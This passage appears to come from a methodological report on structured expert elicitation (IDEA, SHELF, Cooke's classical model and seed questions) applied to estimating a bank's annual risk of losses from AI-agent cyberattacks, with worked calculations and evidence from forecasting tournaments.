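**IDEA** stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Participants give private estimates in two rounds, with a moderated discussion in between. In the reef study, they had two weeks to research the questions and give their first answers. Each then received a graph of the group's anonymous estimates, and the groups debated by email for ten days. Everyone then gave final answers, which the researchers averaged. The whole process took five weeks and needed only a conference call, email and PDF forms.

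The discussion is meant to expose misreadings and bring out evidence, not to produce agreement. One participant first estimated 60 starfish per survey tow, then looked at the data again and cut the estimate to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Of the 44 people who changed any of their best estimates, 36 became more accurate overall. The share of true values inside the groups' 80% intervals rose from 69% to 77%. There was no control group, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look rather than from the discussion. When the groups' average estimates changed, they improved only about half the time.

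*A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) lists biosecurity, engineering and political forecasting as other subjects where IDEA has been used. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* used it with 33 participants to score emerging issues in military AI and human enhancement. The organisers recruited partly by asking participants to suggest others, which is convenient but can fill a panel with people who think alike.

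**SHELF**, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, brings the experts together, usually in one room, to agree on a single distribution:

1. The organisers compile a dossier of evidence, the experts add to it, and everyone practises on a trial question.
2. The group agrees on an exact definition of the quantity.
3. Each expert privately writes down a plausible range, then a median, then quartiles (the points that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the probability).
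4. A facilitator reveals the answers and asks the experts to explain their differences by referring to the dossier.
5. The group decides what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.
6. The facilitator fits a curve to that judgement, explains what it implies and revises it until the group accepts it.

O'Hagan led such a workshop for a project commissioned by the UK Department of Health, in which five experts estimated how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. Their private answers differed widely. Asking for medians again might have led the experts to haggle over a compromise, so for the group judgement O'Hagan asked for the probabilities of values above and below three chosen points. SHELF's forms record conflicts of interest and what the group said, without attributing remarks to individuals, so outsiders can check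 the reasoning. But O'Hagan's form doesn't show that anyone questioned the group's 20% chance of an increase of more than 4%, although only one expert had privately put that chance below 25%.

O'Hagan, who developed SHELF with Jeremy Oakley, reports that experts asked to take the impartial observer's point of view have never failed to agree. This shows that the method is workable, but a group can agree on a wrong answer, especially if its members defer to a dominant colleague. Experts who argue for their own views don't always converge. In Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, and neither group changed the other's views much. Taking the observer's point of view avoids this deadlock because nobody has to give up a personal view, but the final curve may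 not show their disagreement.

O'Hagan objects that an average of several experts' distributions doesn't represent anyone's belief, whereas SHELF's result at least represents what an imagined observer would believe. A bank cares more about accuracy, and no experiment has established which protocol is the most accurate. Such an experiment would have to assign many real experts at random to different protocols and ask them questions whose answers later became known.

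IDEA is probably the best choice for the bank, because its experts work for different companies and can't easily meet, and the directors need to see how far the experts disagree. It still takes time. SaferAI found that a single risk model could require up to a month of part-time work from each expert. A SHELF workshop may be worth the effort for the number of attempts, the factor with the least data. The experts could then answer a Delphi questionnaire on the other factors, as experts did in the health project. According to SHELF's website, an untrained facilitator who follows the documentation carefully should be able to do a competent job, but O'Hagan's article calls for an experienced one. An experienced facilitator is the safer choice when the panel includes competitors.

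### From four answers to a curve

IDEA's standard format has four questions. For the number of attempts, the bank's analyst would ask:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number of serious attempts that AI agents will make on the bank in 2027?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible number?
3. Realistically, what is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

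The format comes from *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010), by Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues. They found that experts were less overconfident when they chose the confidence level for an interval themselves than when they were given a fixed level, such as 80%.

The main alternative is to ask for the 5%, 50% and 95% points of the expert's distribution:

- Which number is so low that you see only a 1 in 20 chance of fewer attempts?
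- Which number is as likely to be too high as too low?
- Which number is so high that you see only a 1 in 20 chance of more attempts?

These answers define a distribution more directly, but O'Hagan doubts that people can judge the outer points. In a small experiment, people planned a taxi ride to Heathrow that normally takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95% sure would be enough, and others a time they were "almost sure" would be enough. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes, which suggests that people take 95% to mean simply "very likely". SHELF therefore fits its curves to quartiles or thirds, which only require experts to divide the possible values into equally likely ranges. But the shape of the chosen curve then determines the extremes, which may matter most to the bank.

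Suppose an expert answers IDEA's questions with 2, 10, 4 and 60%. To compare this with a colleague who was 80% confident, the analyst converts both answers to the same level. Hemming and colleagues stretch each side of the interval in proportion:

new lower limit = best − (best − lowest) × target confidence / stated confidence

new upper limit = best + (highest − best) × target confidence / stated confidence

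For a target of 90%, the ratio is 90/60 = 1.5. The lower limit becomes 4 − 2 × 1.5 = 1, and the upper limit becomes 4 + 6 × 1.5 = 13. If the remaining 10% is split evenly between the two tails, these limits are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

The analyst then needs a curve that covers only positive numbers and allows a long upper tail, such as a lognormal. A lognormal curve with those two points has a median of √(1 × 13) = 3.6 and an average of 4.9. If there is a 5% chance of access and a 20% chance that access costs $1 million, the annual rate of $1 million losses is 4.9 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.049.

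Stretching in proportion, however, makes the interval too narrow. On a bell curve, a 60% interval extends 0.84 standard deviations to each side and a 90% interval extends 1.64, so the ratio should be about 1.95. Hemming and colleagues use the simple formula mainly to let experts compare answers during the discussion, and they invite experts to correct the result. For the final estimate, it is better to fit the curve to the expert's own answers, treating 2 and 10 as the 20% and 80% points. The 90% interval then runs from 0.9 to 22, the average is 7.1, and the annual rate is 0.071, which is 45% higher than proportional stretching gives from the same answers.

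The analyst can check a curve against the expert's best estimate of 4. The second curve has a median of 4.5, which is close to 4, but its peak is at 1.8. IDEA's question is unclear about whether "best" means the most likely value, the median or the average, and an expert who meant the most likely value should reject this curve. The analyst should show the expert the curve and point out that it implies a 1 in 20 chance of more than 22 attempts.

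### Small probabilities

The proportional formula can also give impossible results. If an expert puts the chance of a loss at 4%, with a range of 1% to 10% and 60% confidence, the lower limit of the 90% interval is 4% − 3% × 1.5 = −0.5%. Hemming and colleagues cut such intervals off at the nearest possible value, but a limit of zero makes little sense for a bank that criminals attack every day. The analyst can instead stretch the ratios between the estimates. The best estimate is 4 times the lowest, and 4^1.5 = 8, so the new lower limit is 4% / 8 = 0.5%. The upper limit becomes 15.8%.

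How the analyst asks for a small probability can matter far more than the choice of formula. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about threats to humanity's survival, the median estimate was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another, a 750,000-fold difference. The two versions differed in whether people answered in percentages or odds and in the examples of other probabilities they saw, so either could have caused the drop.

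Experts may be less easily swayed. In a discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee expected a smaller effect on specialists, who already had views on the subject, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. A commenter agreed but pointed out that the effect could still be a factor of a thousand. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a request for advice on its research, the institute gives a possible explanation for the effect: people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once asked to think about it.

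The bank's analyst can test for this by asking half the panel for a percentage and the other half to complete "1 in …". If the medians are 4% and 1 in 400, the format may account for much of the sixteenfold difference, and averaging the two would hide the problem. The analyst can also ask how many of 1,000 similar banks would suffer such a loss next year, which turns 4% into 40 banks and 0.25% into two or three. Online forms should accept decimals, because on a slider that moves in whole percentage points, someone whose estimate is 0.3% has to choose between 0% and 1%.

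Comparisons with known risks help people judge whether a number is reasonable. In the bank example, human criminals cause losses of at least $1 million at a rate of 1.2% a year, so an expert who answers 4% for AI agents is predicting more than three times as many such losses. The expert may have good reasons, but should state them. The analyst should make the comparison only after the expert has answered privately, because any number mentioned beforehand can influence the answer.

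### Anchoring, overconfidence and recent news

A number mentioned in a question can pull people's estimates toward it, an effect called anchoring. O'Hagan demonstrated it with about 180 people on ten training courses, who estimated how many Muslims the 2011 census had counted in England and Wales. Half first gave the probability that the number was above 8 million, and half first gave the probability that it was above 2 million. Each person then answered the other question. On average, those who saw 8 million first gave higher probabilities on both questions. An analyst who asks experts whether the chance of a loss is above 10% may therefore get a higher estimate of that chance than one who asks whether it is above 1%.

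In SHELF and IDEA, experts produce their own numbers and give the ends of the range before their best estimate, so that the best estimate can't act as an anchor. O'Hagan's experiment is good evidence for not suggesting numbers to experts, but the order of the questions seems to matter little. In three online experiments with 550 people in total, asking for the best estimate last made it slightly more accurate on average, but didn't significantly change the width of the ranges or how often they contained the true value.

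In those experiments, participants remained overconfident even with IDEA's four questions. Their 80% intervals contained the true value only 62% to 67% of the time. Expertise doesn't necessarily reduce overconfidence. When IT professionals and students answered questions about the IT industry and a university, both groups were about equally overconfident. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. O'Hagan suggests that some of the apparent overconfidence may come from researchers choosing questions with surprising answers. Experts who fear the consequences of a mistake may instead give ranges that are too wide.

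Another remedy is to divide the range of possible values into intervals and have people give a probability for each. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010) reports that this reduced overconfidence, and that people who had done it considered a wider range of values when they later gave ordinary 90% intervals. However, people tend to spread probability too evenly over whatever categories they see. O'Hagan asked course participants how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. They gave "less than 60" an average probability of 7.7% when it was one category, and a total of 10.4% when it was split in two. The sample was small, but the effect would be serious for rare events, where a few extra percentage points can double the estimate. The bank's analyst could use the method for the number of attempts, but should avoid it for the chance of a loss.

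Recent news affects estimates because people judge events to be more likely when examples come easily to mind. An expert asked about attacks on banks may think first of the attack on Hugging Face, although no criminals were behind it. SHELF's remedy is the dossier, which shows every expert the older and less memorable evidence. For the bank, it should include failed attacks and the number of bank-years without a loss. O'Hagan gives no experimental evidence that a dossier works, so the analyst should also check how much experts change their estimates in response to news. In the earlier example, one new loss in 50 bank-years raised the rate from 0.012 to 0.015, so an expert who triples an estimate after one headline needs other evidence to justify the change.

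Calibration training gives people practice in matching their confidence to how often they are right. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* describes a test with 153 business students, who made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of the app's more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. The training was general rather than about football, which suggests the skill transfers to new subjects. But the study was exploratory and compared matched students, so differences between the groups could explain part of the gain.

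Calibration training is less likely to help with rare events. Someone who learns to say 70% instead of 90% about a football game may not have learned to tell a 1% chance from a 4% chance. The bank's panel should therefore also practise on some unlikely events, such as whether a given company will report a data breach next month.

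## Weighting experts by their measured performance

After the experts answer, the analyst must combine their distributions for the same quantity into one. Suppose expert A's distribution for the bank's annual rate of losses of at least $1 million to AI agents has a mean of 0.02, and expert B's has a mean of 0.20. With equal weights, the combined mean is 0.11, so at an average of $3 million per loss the bank should expect to lose $330,000 a year. If A deserves all the weight, the expected loss is $60,000 a year.

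One way to decide is to test both experts on seed questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed the classical model, the best-known method for turning the results into weights, and described it in a 1991 book. Researchers have since used it on nuclear safety, volcanoes, melting ice sheets and food poisoning.

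### Scoring the answers

For each seed question, the expert gives the 5%, 50% and 95% points of a distribution. These three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. A well-calibrated expert should find that 5% of the true answers fall below the 5% point, 45% between the 5% and 50% points, 45% between the 50% and 95% points, and 5% above the 95% point. Let A and B each answer ten seed questions, with these results:

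| Where the true answer fell | Expected out of 10 | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% point | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Between the 5% and 50% points | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Between the 50% and 95% points | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% point | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

B's 90% ranges caught only three of the ten answers. To put a number on this, the model compares the observed shares s with the expected shares p, using a measure called relative entropy:

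I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

The result is zero if the shares match, and it grows as they move apart. An interval with no answers in it adds nothing to the sum. For A, the sum is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.044. For B, it is 1.057.

The analyst then multiplies by twice the number of questions, which gives 0.89 for A and 21.1 for B. If an expert is well calibrated and the questions are independent, this quantity approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The statistical accuracy score is the probability that such a variable is at least as large as the observed value:

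- expert A: P(χ² ≥ 0.89) = 0.83
- expert B: P(χ² ≥ 21.1) = 0.0001

A score near 1 means the results fit the expert's stated probabilities well. A score near zero, like B's, means such a poor fit would be very unlikely if those probabilities were right. A's score is the highest possible on ten questions; nobody can reach 1, because ten answers cannot split exactly into 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. An expert whose ranges were wide enough to contain all ten answers, five on each side of the median, would score 0.55.

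The score falls quickly as the number of misses increases. An expert with two answers in each outer interval and three in each inner one scores 0.10, while an expert with three in each outer interval and two in each inner one scores 0.002.

The second score, information, rewards narrow ranges. For each question the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's numbers and the true answer, and extends it at both ends, usually by 10% of its width. If rᵢ is the fraction of that extended range covered by the expert's interval i, then:

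information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄), averaged over the questions

Suppose one question is how many ransomware attacks an insurer's clients reported last quarter, and the numbers run from 10 to 110, so the extended range is 0 to 120. A answers 24, 48 and 84, and B answers 36, 48 and 66. A's information score is 0.39. B's range is half as wide, and B's score is 0.97. For quantities that vary by large factors, the analyst can do the same calculation on a logarithmic scale.

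### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the accuracy score is below a cut-off:

weight = accuracy × information, if accuracy ≥ cut-off

The combined distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions, which statisticians call a linear pool. If 0.39 and 0.97 are typical of the experts' answers, A's weight is 0.83 × 0.39 = 0.32, and B's is 0.0001 × 0.97, or about 0.0001. A therefore gets 99.97% of the total weight and B gets 0.03%. The combined mean annual rate is 0.9997 × 0.02 + 0.0003 × 0.20 = 0.02005.

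The analyst sets the cut-off by trying different values, scoring each resulting mixture on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeping the value that gives the best score. Any cut-off between 0.0001 and 0.83 would exclude B and leave the bank with A's 0.02. Cooke explains in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* that the cut-off also has a theoretical purpose, because with it experts get their best long-run score by stating what they really believe. Cooke rejects searching directly for the weights that make the mixture score best, because those weights would often not reflect how well each expert had done, and experts might distort their answers to influence the result.

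A common variant calculates the information score separately for each question. An expert who gives a wide range on an unfamiliar subject then has less influence on the answer to that question.

Accuracy affects the product far more than information does. B was about 2.5 times as informative as A, but A's accuracy score was more than 8,000 times as high. Cooke intended information to matter mainly when comparing experts who are about equally well calibrated. In most real panels, the best and worst accuracy scores differ by a factor of at least 10,000, so one or two people often get nearly all the weight.

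The choice of that person can depend heavily on which seed questions are used. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. Researchers recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received some weight with at least one set, and seven of those eight received all of the weight with some sets and none with others.

Ten questions are enough to identify an expert who is as overconfident as B, but not to separate good experts from mediocre ones. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, there is still a 38% chance that they will contain at least eight of the ten answers.

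### The evidence from professional studies

Experts vary widely in calibration. In Cooke's collection of 49 studies from 2006 to 2019, only 140 of 530 experts had an accuracy score of at least 0.05. The studies covered subjects from volcanic eruptions to antibiotic resistance, and paying clients commissioned most of them.

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) found that performance weighting got a higher combined score than equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies available at the time. This comparison overstates the advantage of performance weighting because it uses the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that earlier comparisons of this kind also judged the result by the same formula that had produced the weights.

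In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested whether the advantage would hold on new questions. Clemen left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng repeated the exercise on more studies and found a significant advantage with 28 studies but no significant advantage with 40.

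Cooke's main objection is that leaving out one question biases the test. If ten coin tosses give five heads and five tails, two experts who put the chance of heads at 80% and 20% have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the mixture gives tails a 50% chance. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the expert who favoured heads looks four times as good as the other, and the mixture gives tails only a 32% chance. The analyst then tests that mixture on the removed tail. Every removal tilts the mixture against the result it is tested on, and over ten tosses this makes the method look almost 90 times worse than it is.

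Larger test sets reduce the problem. Cooke (2008) split the seed questions in half for each of 13 panels with at least 16 questions, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Colson and Cooke tried every way of using 80% of the questions to set the weights and the other 20% to test them (45 ways for a set of ten questions). On average across these splits, performance weighting scored higher in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the methods were equally good.

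In Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, the count rose to 42 of 49 studies. The advantage of performance weighting came entirely from narrower ranges. On the test questions, the average accuracy score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. An analyst who would rather give a wide range than miss a large loss may prefer equal weights.

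The same researchers tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. They shuffled each panel's answers at random among its members 1,000 times and compared the shuffled panels with the real one. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average accuracy should exceed that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, which is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others, although the researchers estimate that about one panel in five may have no real differences between its experts.

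Performance weighting improves single best guesses, but most of the reported gain comes from asking experts for distributions and pooling them, which needs no seed questions. Cooke and colleagues report improvements of 65% for performance weighting and 46% for equal weighting, both compared with averaging the experts' medians. These percentages mean that averaging the medians typically gave errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting and 1.46 times as large as equal weighting. Pooling the distributions with equal weights therefore cut the typical error by 32%, and performance weights cut the remaining error by another 12%.

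Cooke's more recent work reaches the same conclusion using a different measure. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) reports that the average error across the 49 studies was 2.2 times the true value with performance weights, 3.8 times with equal weights and 1,472 times when medians were averaged. A few enormous misses account for most of the last figure, so the ranking is more informative than the size of the gap. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that adding experts makes averages of single guesses less accurate but improves the accuracy of panels that give distributions.

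Critics have also argued that it is hard to build a reliable and valid measure of expertise for setting weights. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) replies that one such critique did not consider the extensive public data on how experts perform. Those data show that experts' scores on some questions predict their scores on others in the same study. But Cooke and close collaborators did much of the favourable analysis, and it tested predictions against other seed questions because the true values clients wanted to know rarely became available. If the seed questions differ from the target question, the experts who do best on the seeds may not do best on the target.

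Equal weighting is harder to beat in some other fields. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), which combines economists' inflation forecasts, uses equal weights as its main benchmark because they are difficult to outperform. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) beat the simple average on a long-running survey of economic forecasters with a more elaborate method. That method learned its weights from many past forecasts with known outcomes, which the bank does not have.

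None of the 49 studies was about AI or cyberattacks. The closest subjects were terrorism and political violence, where attackers also choose their targets and change their methods, and the panels on those subjects did badly.

### Seed questions with a common cause

The political violence panel answered 21 seed questions. Eight of them were about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region of the world. If one unexpected cause had raised attacks everywhere that year, an expert could have missed all eight because of it, but the classical model would have counted eight separate failures.

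*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) found that in simulations with 100 strongly related questions, 68% of perfectly calibrated experts got accuracy scores below 0.05, when only 5% should have. Adding more questions of the same kind makes the problem worse, because the apparent evidence grows faster than the real evidence. If the results of every pair of questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, then no matter how many questions there are, they provide no more evidence than about 15 independent ones.

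A simple correction replaces the number of questions in the formula with the effective number of independent ones. If the bank's ten seed questions count as only five independent ones, B's accuracy score rises from 0.0001 to 0.014 and B's weight from 0.03% to nearly 4%, which raises the combined annual rate from 0.020 to 0.027. The effective number is difficult to estimate because a surprise that affects every question looks the same as a bias that affects every expert.

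In Calleo's main estimate, the political violence panel's 21 questions were worth about 11. All 15 experts who answered every question had accuracy scores below 0.001, yet the usual method gave one of them 98.2% of the weight. The correction moved 13 percentage points of that weight to two others but did not change the conclusion that the whole panel was poorly calibrated on these questions.

Calleo also simulated panels of eight experts, using 20 seed questions to set the weights and 40 new questions to test them. With the best-scoring cut-off, performance weighting was little or no better than equal weighting. Without a cut-off, its error score was 13% to 19% lower than that of equal weighting. Correcting for related questions made the accuracy scores more trustworthy but did not improve the forecasts, because the uncorrected scores were too low for everyone and the better experts still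 mostly scored higher.

These simulations suggest that an analyst who uses performance weights should leave out the cut-off, though this loses the theoretical guarantee that honesty gives the best long-run score. The results from real studies are less clear. When Cooke and colleagues compared single best guesses, whether the best version had a cut-off depended on the measure of error.

### Other ways to combine experts

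Many analysts average the experts' percentiles instead of their distributions. If expert A's 90% range for the annual rate is 0.005 to 0.05 and expert B's is 0.08 to 0.40, averaging the endpoints gives a range of about 0.04 to 0.23. That range excludes almost all of the values that A considers likely. An equally weighted pool of the two distributions gives almost a 50% chance that the rate is below 0.05.

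Both methods give the same mean rate, 0.11, so the choice doesn't affect the expected loss. But averaging percentiles makes the range far too narrow when experts disagree. Colson and Cooke report that the resulting distributions had accuracy scores below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies. Averaging medians can also give an inaccurate estimate. In a food safety study at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of the pooled distributions were close to the true number, 200.

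Geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities. This concentrates the result where experts agree and pulls it towards the lower probability where they disagree. The geometric mean of 1% and 99% is about 10%, while the ordinary average is 50%. One expert who considers a loss nearly impossible can therefore outweigh several who disagree.

Some models use experts' ratings of themselves. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), a cyber risk model, weights estimates of how well security controls work by each expert's self-rated expertise. Self-ratings are easy to collect, but in the Great Barrier Reef study self-rated knowledge did not predict accuracy.

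Forecasting tournaments use a longer record. The Good Judgment Project, which won a five-year US government tournament, gave more weight to forecasters who had good track records and to those who updated their forecasts often. According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the project's best combined forecasts beat the combined forecasts of all participants by about 10%. Colson and Cooke think the project supports performance weighting, because singling out superforecasters in effect gave zero weight to 98% of the participants.

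The project also "extremised" the combined forecast, pushing it towards 0% or 100%. The reasoning is that if several people with different evidence lean the same way, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any of them has. A common method is to raise the odds to a power. Squaring the bank's odds of 4 to 96 would reduce the estimated chance of a loss from 4% to 0.17%. An adjustment that large is hard to justify when the experts have all read the same few incident reports.

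Tournament records are useful for choosing panel members. Using them to weight answers to the bank's question has two drawbacks. Most tournament questions concern politics and economics, and their answers arrive too slowly to show whether forecasters who say 1% are more accurate than those who say 4%.

### Finding seed questions for AI agent attacks

Good seed questions require the same knowledge and judgement as the target question. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used past changes in food prices as seeds. Similar seeds are hard to find for a crime with almost no track record. Cooke and colleagues suggest describing the measurement that would answer the target question if it were possible, then looking for similar measurements that someone has made but not published. They recommend having a subject specialist on the analyst's team.

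The bank's analyst could take seeds from several places:

| Source | Example question | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished benchmark results | How many of 40 private hacking tasks did a new AI model solve? | Knowledge of what agents can do |
| Next quarter's public counts | How many victims will ransomware gangs name on their websites from January to March 2027? | Knowledge of how active criminals are |
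| Incident findings not yet public | In how many of a security firm's last 30 investigations had the intruder reached a payment system? | Knowledge of what happens after a break-in |
| An insurer's private claims | How many of 5,000 business clients lost at least $1 million to intruders last year? | Judgement about how rare large losses are |

**Unpublished benchmark results** are quick to produce, since a testing organisation can run a new model on private tasks within days. They suit questions about the chance of access, especially if the test uses a realistic copy of a bank's network. But an expert can know what a model can do without knowing how many criminals will use it against banks. Seed questions about benchmarks would also favour AI evaluators over incident responders, and evaluators may already have seen the results. If all the questions are about one model, one surprise about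 that model affects every answer.

**Next quarter's counts** of ransomware victims or newly published software flaws have the advantage that nobody can look them up beforehand. They also cover the number of attempts, the factor for which the bank has least data. But someone who extends last year's trend may do well without knowing anything about AI agents. The counts also depend on what gets reported, since gangs choose which victims to name and new reporting rules can change the number of recorded flaws. Ten counts for the same quarter, split by country or software maker, have the same weakness as the eight terrorism questions. If the experts answer in December, the analyst can't score them until April, when a quarter of the bank's forecast year is over.

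**Unpublished incident findings** come closest to the target question because they concern real intruders and real defences, and some may involve agents. They are hard to get because a security firm may refuse to share its clients' cases. The analyst also has to exclude that firm's staff from those questions, and the cases include only intrusions that somebody noticed. Findings about unsanctioned agent actions at AI developers may be easier to get, but they are a poor test for this question because no criminal chose the victim.

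Private insurance claims can test how well an expert estimates the rates of rare events, which most seed questions do not. Among 5,000 companies, an annual rate of 0.02 losses per company means about 100 losses, and a rate of 0.20 means about 1,000, so one year of claims clearly distinguishes the two. However, the intruders in those claims are mostly people, and last year's losses may be a poor guide to what agents will do next year.

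No single source covers all three of the bank's factors, so the analyst should use several, which also makes one surprise less likely to affect every answer. Most of the studies that Colson and Cooke examined had about ten seed questions, which is a sensible minimum, but more questions help. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models and found that going from 5 to 50 seed questions per subject raised the panels' share of correct answers from 85.9% to 87.4%. Human experts have limited patience, and *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) treats the demand on their time as the main drawback of adding questions.

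An incident responder may be excellent on seed questions about attempts and poor on those about benchmarks, while an evaluator may be the opposite. A single weight for each person averages their performance across both kinds of question, so the evaluator could get most of the influence over the estimate of attempts. Separate weights for each factor would avoid this but require about 30 seed questions instead of 10.

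Seed questions also have to suit the elicitation procedure. IDEA gives experts time to research their answers, so a seed question whose answer is already public tests only whether they found it. The analyst can either ask such questions in a supervised call or use only questions whose answers are private or not yet known.

### When equal weighting is safer

The bank's analyst should weight the experts equally if there are fewer than about ten seed questions, if the questions share an obvious common cause, or if they test a different skill from the one the target requires. In each case the scores may look precise but measure the wrong thing.

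Even with good seed questions, the experts' results may be a reason not to use performance weights. If nobody on the panel does well, performance weighting mostly picks the least bad expert. In Colson and Cooke's cross-validation, its combined score was typically 1.54 times that of equal weighting when the best expert's accuracy score was above 0.05, but only 1.14 times when it was below. The analyst should also recalculate after removing each seed question and each expert in turn. If the annual rate jumps between 0.02 and 0.20 depending on one question, the weights are too unstable to use. Colson and Cooke similarly suggest that an analyst might choose equal weights if performance weights do better on the questions used to set them but worse on questions held back.

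Equal weighting is sometimes the less cautious choice. It gives the bank a higher estimate here only because the expert who did badly on the seeds also gave the higher rate. If A had said 0.20 and B 0.02, performance weighting would have given 0.20 and equal weighting 0.11. Equal weighting also lets one badly calibrated expert dominate the mean. In the bank's case, B contributes 0.10 of the 0.11.

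The bank could reasonably ask the seed questions anyway, use equal weights for the main estimate unless the seed questions pass these checks, and calculate the performance-weighted estimate for comparison. If the two estimates are as far apart as 0.11 and 0.02, the analyst should talk to B again before discarding either. B may have misread the question or be overconfident, but B may also know of a criminal group that A has never heard of, and ten questions about other things can't rule that out.

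## How well people have forecast AI progress and rare events

Seed questions test an expert on about ten answers. Tournaments and standing panels have asked hundreds of people many more questions about AI, and enough of the answers are now known to judge their forecasts. Most of these people underestimated how fast AI would improve, including at hacking. But nobody has shown that they can reliably estimate the probability of an event like the bank's loss, because such events are too new and too rare.

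### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Both groups had given low probabilities to the AI outcomes that occurred.

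| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
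| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes in the table all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. That makes them weaker evidence of the specialists' skill than four independent outcomes would be. Multiplying each group's probabilities puts the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 500 for the specialists and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, but those figures would be right only if the outcomes were independent.

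Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the specialists were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Specialists may expect fast progress in their own field, which would fit the results for both AI, where progress was fast, and carbon capture, where it wasn't.

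Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Members of the public did far worse. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending the trend.

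The organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose views on long-term risk to trust. The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risks, so the results did not settle this eightfold disagreement. If the bank's experts disagree as widely about a loss that has never happened, a good record of forecasting benchmark scores would not settle which of them is right.

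### A standing panel on AI

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys that it describes in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, people in industry, economists and think-tank staff.

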